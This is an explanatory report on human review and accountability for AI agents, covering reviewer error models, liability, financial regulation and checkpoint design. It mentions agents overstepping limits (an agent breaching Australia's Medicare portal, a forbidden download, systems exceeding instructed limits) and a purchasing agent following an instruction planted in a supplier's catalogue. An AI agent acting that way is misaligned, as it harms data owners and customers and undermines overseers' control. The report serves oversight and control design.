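An AI reviewer can read every line of a long record and does not get bored, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent makes errors in a share $e$ of its work, and a share $s$ of those errors are ones that the reviewing model cannot recognise either. If each of $k$ AI reviewers independently catches a share $c$ of the other errors, the share of work that is still wrong is

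$$e\left[s + (1-s)(1-c)^k\right]$$

If an agent is wrong 10% of the time and each reviewer catches 80% of the errors they can recognise, one reviewer reduces the error rate to 2% and a second reduces it to 0.4%, provided they can recognise every error. If the reviewers share half of the agent's errors, and so can't recognise them, one reviewer reduces the rate only to 6% and a second only to 5.2%. Adding more reviewers of the same kind can't bring it below 5%.

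Nobody has measured well how many errors agents and their reviewers share. Pal and Mueller say that automated reviewers may reproduce an agent's errors, but they did not test this. In the HLER run about health insurance, the agents that understated the flaw used the same model as the agents that wrote the paper. Using a different model does not always prevent shared errors. In the accounting tests, models from two companies took a cost from the same wrong source. A reviewer is most likely to share an agent's errors when it has the same training, reads the same misleading document or relies on the agent's own summary. A reviewer from another model family that recalculates the result from the raw data avoids more of these problems than one that only reads the report.

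The audit agent's score of 0.965 does not show how well it would catch agents' own mistakes, because the researchers planted the errors by changing claims that originally matched the record. An agent's own mistakes may appear in both the report and the record. For example, if an agent used one fly to represent the group and the report correctly says so, an auditor looking for mismatches will find none. Queen and colleagues accept that the test measures how well auditors detect errors in the record, not whether the science is correct. An organisation choosing an AI reviewer should therefore test it on its agents' real mistakes as well as on planted ones.

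People still have to judge whether an agent's method makes sense in the field. In a DiscoveryAgent study of immune cells, an audit found that the system had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes beginning with "CD" as related. This made no biological sense and undermined that round's conclusion. In another project, an economist repeatedly had to stop the system from making causal claims when the aim was only to describe a pattern.

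People also need to check the AI reviewer's findings. In the error-finding experiment, the audit agent reported a numerical error but withdrew the claim when a participant pointed to a figure in the paper. People can find an AI reviewer's false alarms by checking the problems it reports, but to find the errors it missed, they also have to examine a sample of the work it passed.

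## Who is accountable when an agent gets it wrong?

An organisation that uses an agent usually has to answer for the agent's mistakes, even if no employee saw them happen. Deciding whether any individual deserves blame is harder. British financial rules hold a named manager responsible, European law will require a trained overseer for some uses of AI, and most journals accept only human authors. Very few rules require a person to approve each action an agent takes.

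### The responsibility gap

Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) describe how responsibility can disappear when scientists rely too heavily on AI agents. Their essay, *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, appeared in the Hastings Center Report, a bioethics journal. They argue that nobody can hold a machine accountable because it lacks moral agency, the capacity to act on moral choices. But the people overseeing it may not be fully responsible either, if they had too little training, did not know the agent's limits or could not have checked such a complicated result. This leaves a "responsibility gap", in which no one is fully responsible for the error. They compare these researchers to people who crash a Tesla while its driving assistance is on. The harm could spread well beyond science if a government bases a decision about medicine or farming on the faulty result.

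Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) argue in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that scientists who use an agent must answer for what it does. They call it "morally indefensible" to say that no one is responsible when an agent fabricates data. In their example, a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop has caused the damage but is not to blame for it. The parent may be to blame for failing in a duty to supervise the child.

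The two positions are compatible, since the essay warns of what could happen and the later paper proposes a way to prevent it. But someone who is answerable in advance might still be unable to stop an error in time, even if they are watching closely.

### Testing both views on one paper

Sakana AI's machine-written workshop paper is a useful test case because nobody was checking the code when the system let its test data overlap with its training data. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* gives three necessary conditions for responsibility: causal control over the outcome, a moral or legal duty regarding it, and the capacity to be held responsible.

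The AI system caused the overlap but has no such capacity. The workshop's reviewers had a duty to judge the paper but no control over an error they could not see. Sakana's staff meet all three conditions, since they had the code, chose which manuscript to submit, and could have found the duplicates with a few lines of programming. So there was no responsibility gap. Sakana also did much of what Resnik and colleagues ask of a responsible author by publicly disclosing the error and withdrawing the paper.

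Accountability is harder to assign when the work is too long to read. At 400 lines an hour, reading the 42,000 lines of code from one Kosmos run would take 105 hours. It would be harsh to blame a scientist for missing one bad line, but the scientist still chose to publish a result whose code nobody had read. Asking who decided to release the work, rather than who should have spotted the error, resolves most of the supposed gap in accountability.

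Suppose a manager tells a junior analyst to approve 200 of an agent's results a day, and one of them is wrong. The analyst's name is on the approval, but the analyst is the wrong person to blame, because the manager set the pace and had more control over the outcome. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, warns that talk of autonomous systems hides the human labour behind them while exposing the workers who do it to liability.

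Agents will also make errors that no reasonable check would have caught. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for those, but someone can still correct the record and compensate the people harmed. The law often works this way already. For example, an employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

Hosseini and colleagues suggest that research teams appoint an "AI guarantor" to take responsibility for the integrity of AI-assisted work. This would make clear whom to ask, but reviewers miss many errors, so a guarantor would sometimes vouch for work that is wrong. The role is worth having only if the guarantor has time to examine the work and the power to stop publication.

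Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, proposes more specifically that standards should state who is responsible for verifying each AI contribution. If Sakana had needed to name one person responsible for checking the text and another for the code, it would have had to notice that nobody had checked the code. Mo also wants research software to log agents' work automatically. Unlike a human colleague, an agent has no reputation to lose by giving unreliable answers, and its explanation may not match how it reached the result, so scientists have to replace some of their questioning with a record of what the agent did.

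### What financial supervisors require

A bank's agent may run on one company's model, inside another company's software, under instructions that the bank wrote. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together four British regulators, calls this the "many hands problem". ICAEW's *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks?* (2026), an article from the accountants' professional body, reports that, according to the forum, the organisation that deploys the agent remains legally responsible for compliance, however autonomous the agent is. The forum's paper describes existing law, though it is not a statement of policy. Because the bank is responsible, a customer doesn't have to work out which company's part failed. Whether the bank can recover its losses from a supplier depends largely on their contract.

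**United States.** American banks used to follow 2011 guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses from relying on a faulty quantitative model. Three bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced it in April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, so supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

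The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to AI agents. Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that by the summer examiners were asking about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in every routine examination. Banks were answering questions about agents before the OCC had published what its examiners should look for.

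It did so on November 4. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announces a framework for examiners. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for what it previously called artificial intelligence, and it does not indicate how capable a system is. In the framework itself, OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Knight Capital's order router is among the riskier systems.

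The OCC's framework covers both prior approval and monitoring. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the choice between them can depend on the consequences, whether the action is reversible, and how many actions the agent takes. Monitoring counts only if the person has the authority and practical ability to intervene, which would rule out someone watching a screen while 1,500 trades a second go through. Banks may also name accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI. But almost every item is something a bank "may" do, and the framework creates no enforceable requirements. Brokers, by contrast, have to comply with the market access rule that Knight Capital broke.

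**United Kingdom.** The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, says it does "not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI" and will rely on existing rules. The most important of these for accountability is the Senior Managers Regime, which requires firms to set out what each senior manager is responsible for. If a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can penalise that manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, even if the manager never saw the decision that went wrong.

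The FCA reconsidered its approach this year in a review of AI in retail finance. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the Senior Managers Regime will stay as it is, although the firm expects the FCA to clarify how it applies to autonomous AI. The foreword to the FCA's *The Mills Review* expresses doubt that full autonomy would fit the current framework or that British society would accept it. Another law firm, HCR Law, asks whether managers must understand a tool's more complex features or only roughly what it does. If they had to understand every model in detail, they could approve very few of them.

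Some firms doubt that people can keep checking everything agents do. Bank of England (2026) summarises three discussions with banks and insurers, held in late 2025. Several participants said the traditional way of validating a model, by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs, would not be sustainable as agents spread. They also said agents challenge the idea of keeping a human in the loop. Several wanted to put more effort into testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. In February, members of the Bank's AI Consortium, a discussion group with industry, similarly said that keeping a human in the loop may become "increasingly strained" (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

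These firms would save money if supervisors expected less human review, and most of those at the earlier discussions also saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. Still, their doubts are consistent with the evidence that people review agents' work slowly. If the firms are right, a senior manager's "reasonable steps" will have to consist mainly of tested limits, good records and the ability to stop an agent quickly.

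In 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published SAFR, a framework for AI agents. Hopper, in *Regulators Across the Globe Aligning on AI Policy*, a newsletter for finance executives, describes three groups of activities: payments and treasury, wealth advice, and dealing with clients. Each has its own mandate, real-time validation and audit log. A program can do the validation, so the validation requirement does not by itself require human approval. In November 2025, MAS had proposed guidelines that would make boards and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk.

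Hopper adds that agents easily break the ordinary accounting rule that whoever prepares a payment should not also approve and release it. An agent that matches, codes and pays an invoice removes this separation, and the problem may go unnoticed until an auditor asks who reviewed what.

**European Union.** The AI Act comes closest to requiring human involvement in decisions. Its rules for high-risk systems cover those that assess individuals' creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A bank using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the developer must design the system so that they can override or stop it. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. It does not require overseers to approve every loan, and a bank could comply by monitoring the system if that suits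 the risk.

These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. AIhub reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has pushed meaningful enforcement to 2027–2028. Under the European Commission's proposal, the rules would apply no later than December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

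| | Must a person approve each decision? | Who is responsible inside the firm? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (OCC framework) | No, approval or monitoring according to risk | Executives the bank may choose to name | Not enforceable |
| United Kingdom | No | A named senior manager, personally | Binding |
| Singapore (MAS) | No general requirement; validation can be automatic | Board and senior management, in the proposed guidelines | Guidance |
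| European Union (AI Act) | No, but a trained person must be able to override high-risk systems | The overseers the firm assigns, with the firm itself liable | Binding, but delayed |

Suppose an agent wrongly refuses someone a loan, and nobody at the bank sees the decision. In Britain, the FCA could ask the responsible manager what the bank had done to prevent such errors. In the EU, data protection law generally lets the applicant demand that a person reconsider a fully automated refusal. In the US, a law on equal access to credit, much older than agents, requires the lender to give the applicant its main reasons. All three help only after the refusal, and the last two help only if the applicant suspects that something is wrong.

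### Who can be the author of a scientific paper?

Several papers listed ChatGPT as a co-author soon after its release in November 2022. Resnik and colleagues report that most publishers and journals have since banned the practice. They support the ban on philosophical grounds, and also because if another laboratory can't reproduce a result, someone has to explain the data, share the code and retract the paper if necessary.

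They say human authors should supervise the agent, disclose what it did and answer for the work after publication. Supervision means treating the agent like a graduate student who will make some mistakes. Disclosure should include the model's version and whether the agent designed or carried out the experiments. They also suggest giving each agent an identifier, like a microscope's serial number, so that others can trace a recurring error through every paper the agent contributed to. This would be harder than it is for microscopes, because developers keep updating their agents.

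An author who fails to supervise an agent could face a finding of misconduct as well as a retraction. American federal rules on research misconduct cover reckless behaviour as well as deliberate fraud, and Resnik and colleagues argue that using AI to do research without reviewing its output is reckless. On this view, a scientist whose agent invented a dataset could be guilty of misconduct without knowing about the fabrication. Resnik and colleagues admit that such a case would be unprecedented and that institutions need guidance on where negligence ends and recklessness begins. A scientist who checked the data carefully but missed something should be treated differently from one who never checked it.

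One objection to their view is that the head of a laboratory does not usually take full blame for a student's fraud. But the university can expel the student, whereas it has no way to punish an agent. The comparison still gives some support to a milder rule, in which the scientist must always correct the paper but is punished only for poor supervision.

Funders have concentrated on grant applications. In *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* (2025), the US National Institutes of Health said it would not consider proposals substantially developed by AI to be an applicant's original ideas. It also limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. The limit is much easier to enforce than the rule on AI, because nobody can reliably tell whether AI wrote a text.

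If an agent does nearly all the work, a paper may have no eligible author, because the people involved have contributed too little and the agent can't take responsibility. Resnik and colleagues argue that people should contribute more from the start. As a weaker remedy, someone could audit the data, reproduce the experiments or propose another interpretation. Requiring more human work protects accountability, but it might delay a correct and useful result until someone has done enough to qualify as an author.

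Others would separate credit from responsibility, naming the AI as an author while a human remains answerable. Mathematicians are now arguing over credit. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reports that thousands have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. A company can at least answer letters and issue a correction, but a paper that names only a model needs to state separately who will do so.

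Separating the two is least risky in mathematics, where readers can check a proof without trusting its author. It would be riskier for a laboratory study, because readers have to take the author's word for much of what happened.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is testing whether authors understand their own papers. Every submission for 2027 needs a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but they can submit at most five papers, and the conference makes those papers public under their names.

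The video makes it harder for people to submit an agent's proof that they don't understand. It does not show that the proof is right, and an author could rehearse an explanation without being able to answer a difficult question. The public list had 1,665 submissions in November, so if each video lasted 20 minutes, reviewers would need 555 hours to watch them all.

### Medical liability with and without a clinician

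An American patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that the care fell below a reasonable professional standard and caused the harm. Price, Gerke and Cohen apply this to AI in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A doctor who follows AI advice that departs from standard care can be liable if the treatment injures the patient. A doctor who provides standard care is generally not liable, even if the AI recommended something better.

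An agent might keep renewing a patient's blood thinner at the old dose after the patient's kidneys have begun to fail. If a doctor approves the renewal and the kidney results are in the record, the doctor is probably liable, and the agent's recommendation is little defence. The hospital that employs the doctor may also have to pay damages. If the record gave no sign of kidney trouble, the doctor may have met the standard of care. The patient could still sue the agent's developer, but American courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product under the rules on defective goods.

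An approval step can therefore move legal risk onto the clinician without making the patient much safer. This should worry hospitals, because even doctors trained in AI do worse when its advice is wrong. A doctor who has 30 seconds to review each renewal is liable for errors that would take several minutes to find.

If no clinician looked at the renewal, a patient cannot claim that one approved it carelessly. The claim is then mainly against the company that ran the service, for using an unsafe system or failing to monitor it. Utah's insurance requirement settles part of this in advance. The liability of the physician named on the prescription is less certain, because the state's promise not to discipline Doctronic's prescribers does not stop a patient from suing them.

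The European Commission withdrew its planned AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that someone's fault had caused them harm. But the EU kept a revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. An injured patient will have to show that the system was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. When no clinician saw the prescription, this works much better than having to find a person at fault.

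### An error the government did not know about

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

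It was easy to say which company should answer for the agent, so this was not a responsibility gap in Hosseini and colleagues' sense. But until September the government could not investigate, check whose data was at risk or demand changes. Liability rules are of little use to people who don't know anything has happened. A reporting deadline, like the 24 hours in Utah's agreement with Nolla Health, addresses this directly, but a company can only meet it if its monitoring detects the breach.

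## How can an organisation decide which steps a person must check?

A person should check a step when the loss the check is likely to prevent is greater than what the check costs. This comparison is enough for many routine steps, but it works badly when nobody knows how often the agent fails or when a single mistake could ruin the organisation. In those cases, the organisation needs to set fixed limits on what the agent can do.

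### When does a check pay for itself?

Let $p$ be the chance that the agent gets a step wrong, $d$ the share of errors the reviewer catches, $L$ the loss from an error that gets through and $c$ the cost of one review. Checking the step pays when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

In this invented example, a reviewer catches 70% of errors and each review costs \$3. If a missed error costs \$400 and the agent is wrong 2% of the time, a review prevents an average loss of \$5.60, so it is worth doing. If the agent is wrong only 0.5% of the time, a review prevents an average loss of \$1.40 and isn't worth doing. But if a missed error costs \$50,000, a review prevents an average loss of \$175 even at an error rate of 0.5%, and would still pay for itself if the agent made one mistake in 11,000 cases.

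The loss $L$ depends on who would otherwise find the error, and when. If an accountant would notice a wrong posting the next morning and fix it for \$10, then $L$ is \$10, however large the invoice. $L$ is larger for errors that compound through later steps.

Factories have long used a similar rule. Baudin (2017) describes the threshold that the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986 for switching from no inspection to inspecting every item. Deming's rule assumes a stable error rate, but an agent's error rate can jump when its developer updates the model or a supplier changes the layout of its invoices. An organisation therefore needs to check a sample of the work, even for steps that need no checking under the rule, to find out whether $p$ has changed.

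*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, adds the possibility that unreviewed errors spread. If $a$ is the share of actions that nobody reviews, $h$ the expected harm from one of them and $\beta$ the strength of the spread, the average cost per action is

$$c(1-a) + ha(1+\beta a)$$

When $\beta$ is zero, the cheapest choice is to review everything or nothing, as in Deming's rule. When errors spread and $h$ is less than $c$, the cost is lowest at

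$$a = \frac{c-h}{2\beta h}$$

or at full autonomy if this comes to more than 1. With $\beta$ at 1.5 and $h$ at 30% of the cost of a review, the best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. With $h$ at 80% of that cost, it leaves only 8%. The simple rule would leave every action unreviewed in both cases, so ignoring the spread of errors can lead to far too little checking. However, the textbook acknowledges that nobody has measured these quantities in a real deployment.

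### Where the rule breaks down

An organisation rarely knows $p$ when it starts using an agent, but it can learn from its own reviews. If reviewers find no errors in $n$ similar cases, the rate at which they would find them, $p \times d$, is probably below $3/n$ (with 95% confidence). The check costs more than it saves once that rate falls below $c/L$, so the organisation needs about $3L/c$ reviews with no errors found before it can drop the check. With a \$3 review and a \$400 loss, that means 400 reviews, which cost \$1,200. With a \$50,000 loss, it means 50,000 reviews, which cost \$150,000. Most organisations could not collect that much evidence, so they should keep the check or find a way to reduce the loss from an error.

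Expected loss is also a poor guide to rare disasters. A 2.5% chance of losing \$400 and a one-in-ten-million chance of losing \$100 million both have an expected loss of \$10. A small company can absorb the first loss many times, but the second would bankrupt it. Human review may also be impossible, as it was for Knight Capital's trades. A limit built into the software works without an estimate of $p$.

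The rule also underestimates the loss when the same error affects many cases. In a hypothetical example from the textbook, a purchasing agent can spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. One supplier's catalogue page includes an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and pays 20% above the market price forty times before the monthly review. If every order was for the full 50,000 rupees, the company overpaid by about 8,300 rupees per order, or 333,000 in total. A manager who applied the rule to one order might reasonably skip the check, but the relevant loss is everything the same mistake could cost before the next review. Comparing one early order with market prices could have prevented most of the overpayment.

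The rule covers only the steps someone has listed, but an agent may do something unexpected to achieve its assigned goal, as Galletti (2026) warns in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*.

Finally, $d$ can fall when reviewers have more to review. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action at first but becomes less reliable after 25 reviews. When a coding agent sent all 125 of its actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of its actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. These results depend on the fatigue Turan assumed, so they do not show how many reviews a real person can manage. They do show that, besides costing \$3, an extra review can make the reviewer less reliable on other items. In the invented example, ten reviews of \$400 items gain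 \$26 after costs. But if the extra work cuts the reviewer's catch rate on one \$50,000 item from 70% to 50%, the expected loss rises by \$50.

For this reason, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. Above that limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The report also suggests comparing what reviewers catch at their normal pace with what they catch when given enough time, which would give an organisation its own estimate of $d$.

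The textbook also proposes capping total spending on protection at about 37% of the expected loss, a limit taken from Gordon and Loeb's work on information security. In the example with a 2% error rate and a \$400 loss, the expected loss is \$8 and the cap is \$2.94, so it would rule out a \$3 review that prevents \$5.60 in expected losses. The cap is based on the assumption that each extra dollar buys less protection than the last, which may not be true of a single review at a fixed price. It is more useful as a warning about the total budget than as a test for one step.

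### How much should people hand over?

Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University wants people to remain at the centre of scientific work. "Do we need autonomous AI tools in science? I don't think so!" he writes in Newsday. He would have people do the research and AI check it, reversing the usual arrangement. He argues that estimates of the savings from autonomous tools often omit the cost of supervising them and redoing faulty work, and that the tools produce a lot of poor output for people to sort through. He does not think guardrails solve the problem, because AI systems sometimes fail to follow instructions and people can bypass the guardrails.

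Other papers reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable* (Al-Hashimi and Jennings, 2026) accepts full automation in narrow cases but calls it "neither realistic nor desirable as a general model". *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) objects to today's systems rather than to autonomy itself. It says the models' training data leaves out much of what scientists learn from practice and failed experiments, and recommends ways to build agents that could work alone.

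One objection is that people can't keep up with the checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that this problem will grow, because the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it. Hosseini could reply that this is a reason to produce less. His doubts about speed are weakest where a program can score each attempt, as when Anthropic's agents beat experienced researchers' ideas for improving small models. But he also thinks that science is a human activity and that people could lose control over what counts as science, and comparing costs can't settle those concerns.

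Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded the AI ventures LabOS and MedOS, would let agents carry out experiments while scientists set the goals and limits, judge the risks and interpret the results. He told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that instructions should include the sentence "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval."

The comparison is only partly convincing, because a passenger can see whether the car has arrived, while a scientist may not be able to tell whether a conclusion is right. Cong also admits that AI systems sometimes exceed their limits, so his sentence needs to be backed by a software block, as DiscoveryAgent's forbidden download showed. Queen and colleagues would give the scientist a larger role during the work, arguing that experts should be able to refine or replace hypotheses as results come in because the right goal may not be clear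 at the start.

For accountants, a similar model is the way companies already delegate authority to staff. David Lee Kuo Chuen of the Singapore University of Social Sciences told INTHEBLACK, an accounting magazine, that each finance agent able to take material actions should have an identity, a human sponsor, a permitted purpose, a financial limit, approved tools, an expiry date and a way to revoke its authority. A named person would still approve material, irreversible or external actions, such as releasing payments. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) argues more generally that institutions already approve rules instead of every action. An agent would act alone within its limits, ask when it reaches them, and escalate or do nothing beyond them. But an agent can stay within every limit and still be wrong, as the purchasing agent was.

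Many businesses want automatic checks on routine work, with people handling only the exceptions. In the insurance example that Maik Taro Wehmeyer of Taktile gave Mills, most ordinary claims would never reach a person. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes fixed review points, plus extra reviews when an agent behaves unusually or its costs build up. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people often miss hidden defects, but they also say that reviewing everything would defeat the purpose of delegating.

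The main weakness, which Wehmeyer himself identifies, is that an agent may get something wrong "in a way that looks right". Such a case looks routine, so nobody reviews it. The approach therefore depends on how well the filter separates good work from bad. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims contain errors and the filter flags 50 claims, including 12 of the 20. With the earlier figures (a \$3 review, a \$400 loss and a 70% catch rate), reviewing a flagged claim prevents an average loss of \$67, while reviewing a routine one prevents only \$2.36, so only the flagged claims are worth reviewing. If the filter had flagged only eight of the 20 errors, reviewing a routine claim would prevent \$3.54, and every claim would be worth reviewing. An organisation can find out which situation it is in only by checking a random sample of the claims that the filter passed.

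### Setting limits and changing them

An authority limit caps the loss even when nobody knows the error rate. *Provable Compliance* (2026), which proposes a system of payment controls, gives the example of an agent that can pay approved cloud suppliers up to \$5,000 at a time and \$25,000 a month. Without the monthly limit, the agent could repeat a \$4,900 mistake many times. Some larger payment files need two approvers, and the system checks that both approved the same version. During a long run, the software should recheck the agent's permission before each sensitive action, as Reid and colleagues recommend, because someone may have changed the limits since the run began.

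A checkpoint belongs immediately before any action that nobody can undo. The right place for checkpoints is less obvious in work that people can still revise. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) argue for reviewing more often at the start and less often later, because later reviews involve more reading and so take longer. If every review took the same time, their model would space them almost evenly.

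In a test of this principle, an agent wrote a ten-paragraph summary of related research for each of 40 papers, with either three reviews along the way or none. Reviews after paragraphs 1, 4 and 9 gave an average quality score of 5.06 out of 10, compared with 5.05 for reviews after paragraphs 7, 8 and 9, and 3.93 for no review. The early schedule required 38% less reading than the late one. The two schedules' quality scores are too close to separate, so the early schedule's benefit was mostly the saved reading. AI models acted as both the reviewer and the judge, and the reviewer could compare the summary with the paper's real text, which a human supervisor would not have. The principle suits a long report better than a stream of separate invoices, because the hundredth invoice takes no longer to check than the first.

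Random samples show how often the agent makes mistakes in work that looks normal. Collin Jin of Deloitte China told INTHEBLACK that staff should pick entries at random and compare them with the original documents. Bryan Sng, who co-founded an accounting platform built on agents, says staff should also reconcile the output with an independent source, such as a bank statement.

Organisations can widen an agent's autonomy in stages, as Utah does with AI prescriptions. Sng would reduce checking only when there is evidence that the agent is reliable, "not just because three months have passed". The earlier formula gives a target of 400 reviews with no errors found when an error would lose \$400 and a review costs \$3. The target rises to about 630 reviews if reviewers find one error and about 840 if they find two. The count should start again when the organisation changes the model or gives the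 agent a new kind of case.

It is best to decide in advance which failures will make an agent lose autonomy, because managers who already depend on it will be tempted to excuse its failures. To find the cause of a failure, reviewers need a log of each action, the information the agent had at the time and any work it passed to another agent. Reid and colleagues suggest testing the log by asking reviewers to reconstruct a finished workflow from it and counting what they miss.

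### A research workflow, step by step

Suppose an economist asks an agent to study how generative AI has affected wages. The cost of a wrong conclusion is hard to estimate, but the economist can calculate how large it must be to justify a review. If a half-hour review costs \$50, the agent makes a serious data error in 10% of projects and the economist catches 70% of those errors, the review is worth doing when an error would cost more than about \$714. That equals about seven hours of the economist's time at \$100 an hour, and redoing a flawed study would probably take longer.

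1. **Question.** The agent writes down the exact question, the group of workers it will study and the result that would count against its hypothesis. The economist approves this before the agent collects any data. It takes a few minutes and can prevent a competent study of the wrong thing.

2. **Data and cleaning.** The agent downloads the data and proposes cleaning rules, but software keeps the raw files read-only. A program reports how many rows each rule would remove from small and large firms, so the economist can see whether the rules would remove mostly small firms.

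3. **Method.** The economist approves the main analysis before seeing any estimates, and the agent registers it with a date. Bisht and colleagues propose a central register for all hypotheses that AI systems generate. The need for one is clear from the number of analyses an agent can run. If it tries 40 independent tests where no effect exists, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is an 87% chance that at least one will look significant.

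4. **Analysis.** The agent works alone within the approved plan. Programs test the code and stop the run if too many results are missing. If the agent wants to change the question or the main method, it has to ask.

5. **Interpretation.** The economist compares each main claim with the results behind it. This step deserves more time than rereading the code, because experts supported a much smaller share of Kosmos's interpretations than of its data analyses.

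6. **Release.** A program confirms that every reference exists and that the numbers in the text match the results. A person reads a random sample of the references to see whether they support the claims. A colleague repeats the main estimate on data the agent has not used, and a named author then decides whether to publish.

The economist can relax some of these checks in later studies of the same kind. For example, after many projects without problems, a program could approve standard cleaning rules. If an audit finds an invented reference or an analysis the agent did not disclose, the next project goes back to all the checks. The economist should keep approving the question and the release, because those decisions take little time and a mistake in either can waste or discredit the whole study.

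### A finance workflow, step by step

In this example, an agent handles 1,000 supplier invoices a month, and reviewers catch 70% of errors at every step. All the figures in the table are invented. The error rates cover only mistakes that remain after automatic checks, such as comparing the invoice amount with the purchase order.

| Step | Chance of error | Loss if missed | Cost of review | Loss a review prevents | Check |
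|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the amount | 0.1% | \$400 | \$3 | \$0.28 | Program and random sample |
| Match to an order | 0.5% | \$400 | \$3 | \$1.40 | Program and random sample |
| Record as repair or new equipment | 3% | \$600 | \$5 | \$12.60 | Person approves |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 0.5% | \$50,000 | \$15 | \$175 | Person phones the supplier |
| Pay up to \$5,000 | 0.1% | \$1,000 | \$3 | \$0.70 | Program enforces limits |
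| Pay more than \$5,000 | 0.1% | \$20,000 | \$3 | \$14 | Person approves |

If 60 invoices a month involve repairs or equipment, 10 suppliers change their bank details and 40 payments exceed \$5,000, people make 110 checks. Checking a random sample of 50 other invoices as well brings the total cost to \$720. Reviewing every amount, match and small payment too would cost almost \$8,900 more and prevent only about \$2,350 in losses.

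The person who checks new bank details should call a number already on file, because a forged message may include the forger's own number. The agent should not be able to change supplier records itself, a restriction that *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) also includes in its invoice example. The payment software also needs a monthly limit for each supplier, so that nobody can avoid approval by splitting a large bill into small ones.

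The sample of 50 is too small to measure an error rate of 0.5%, but it can show when the agent has become much worse. If a new invoice format raised the rate of matching errors to 5%, reviewers would have an 83% chance of finding at least one in that month's sample. They could then use the log to find every invoice in the new format.

At first, the agent only prepares entries and payments, and staff approve all of them. Once the review results meet the target, the agent can post routine invoices without prior approval, and later make small payments. If a payment goes to the wrong account, or a monthly sample contains several errors, staff go back to approving the affected type of invoice in advance until they have found the cause and the agent has passed the trial again.
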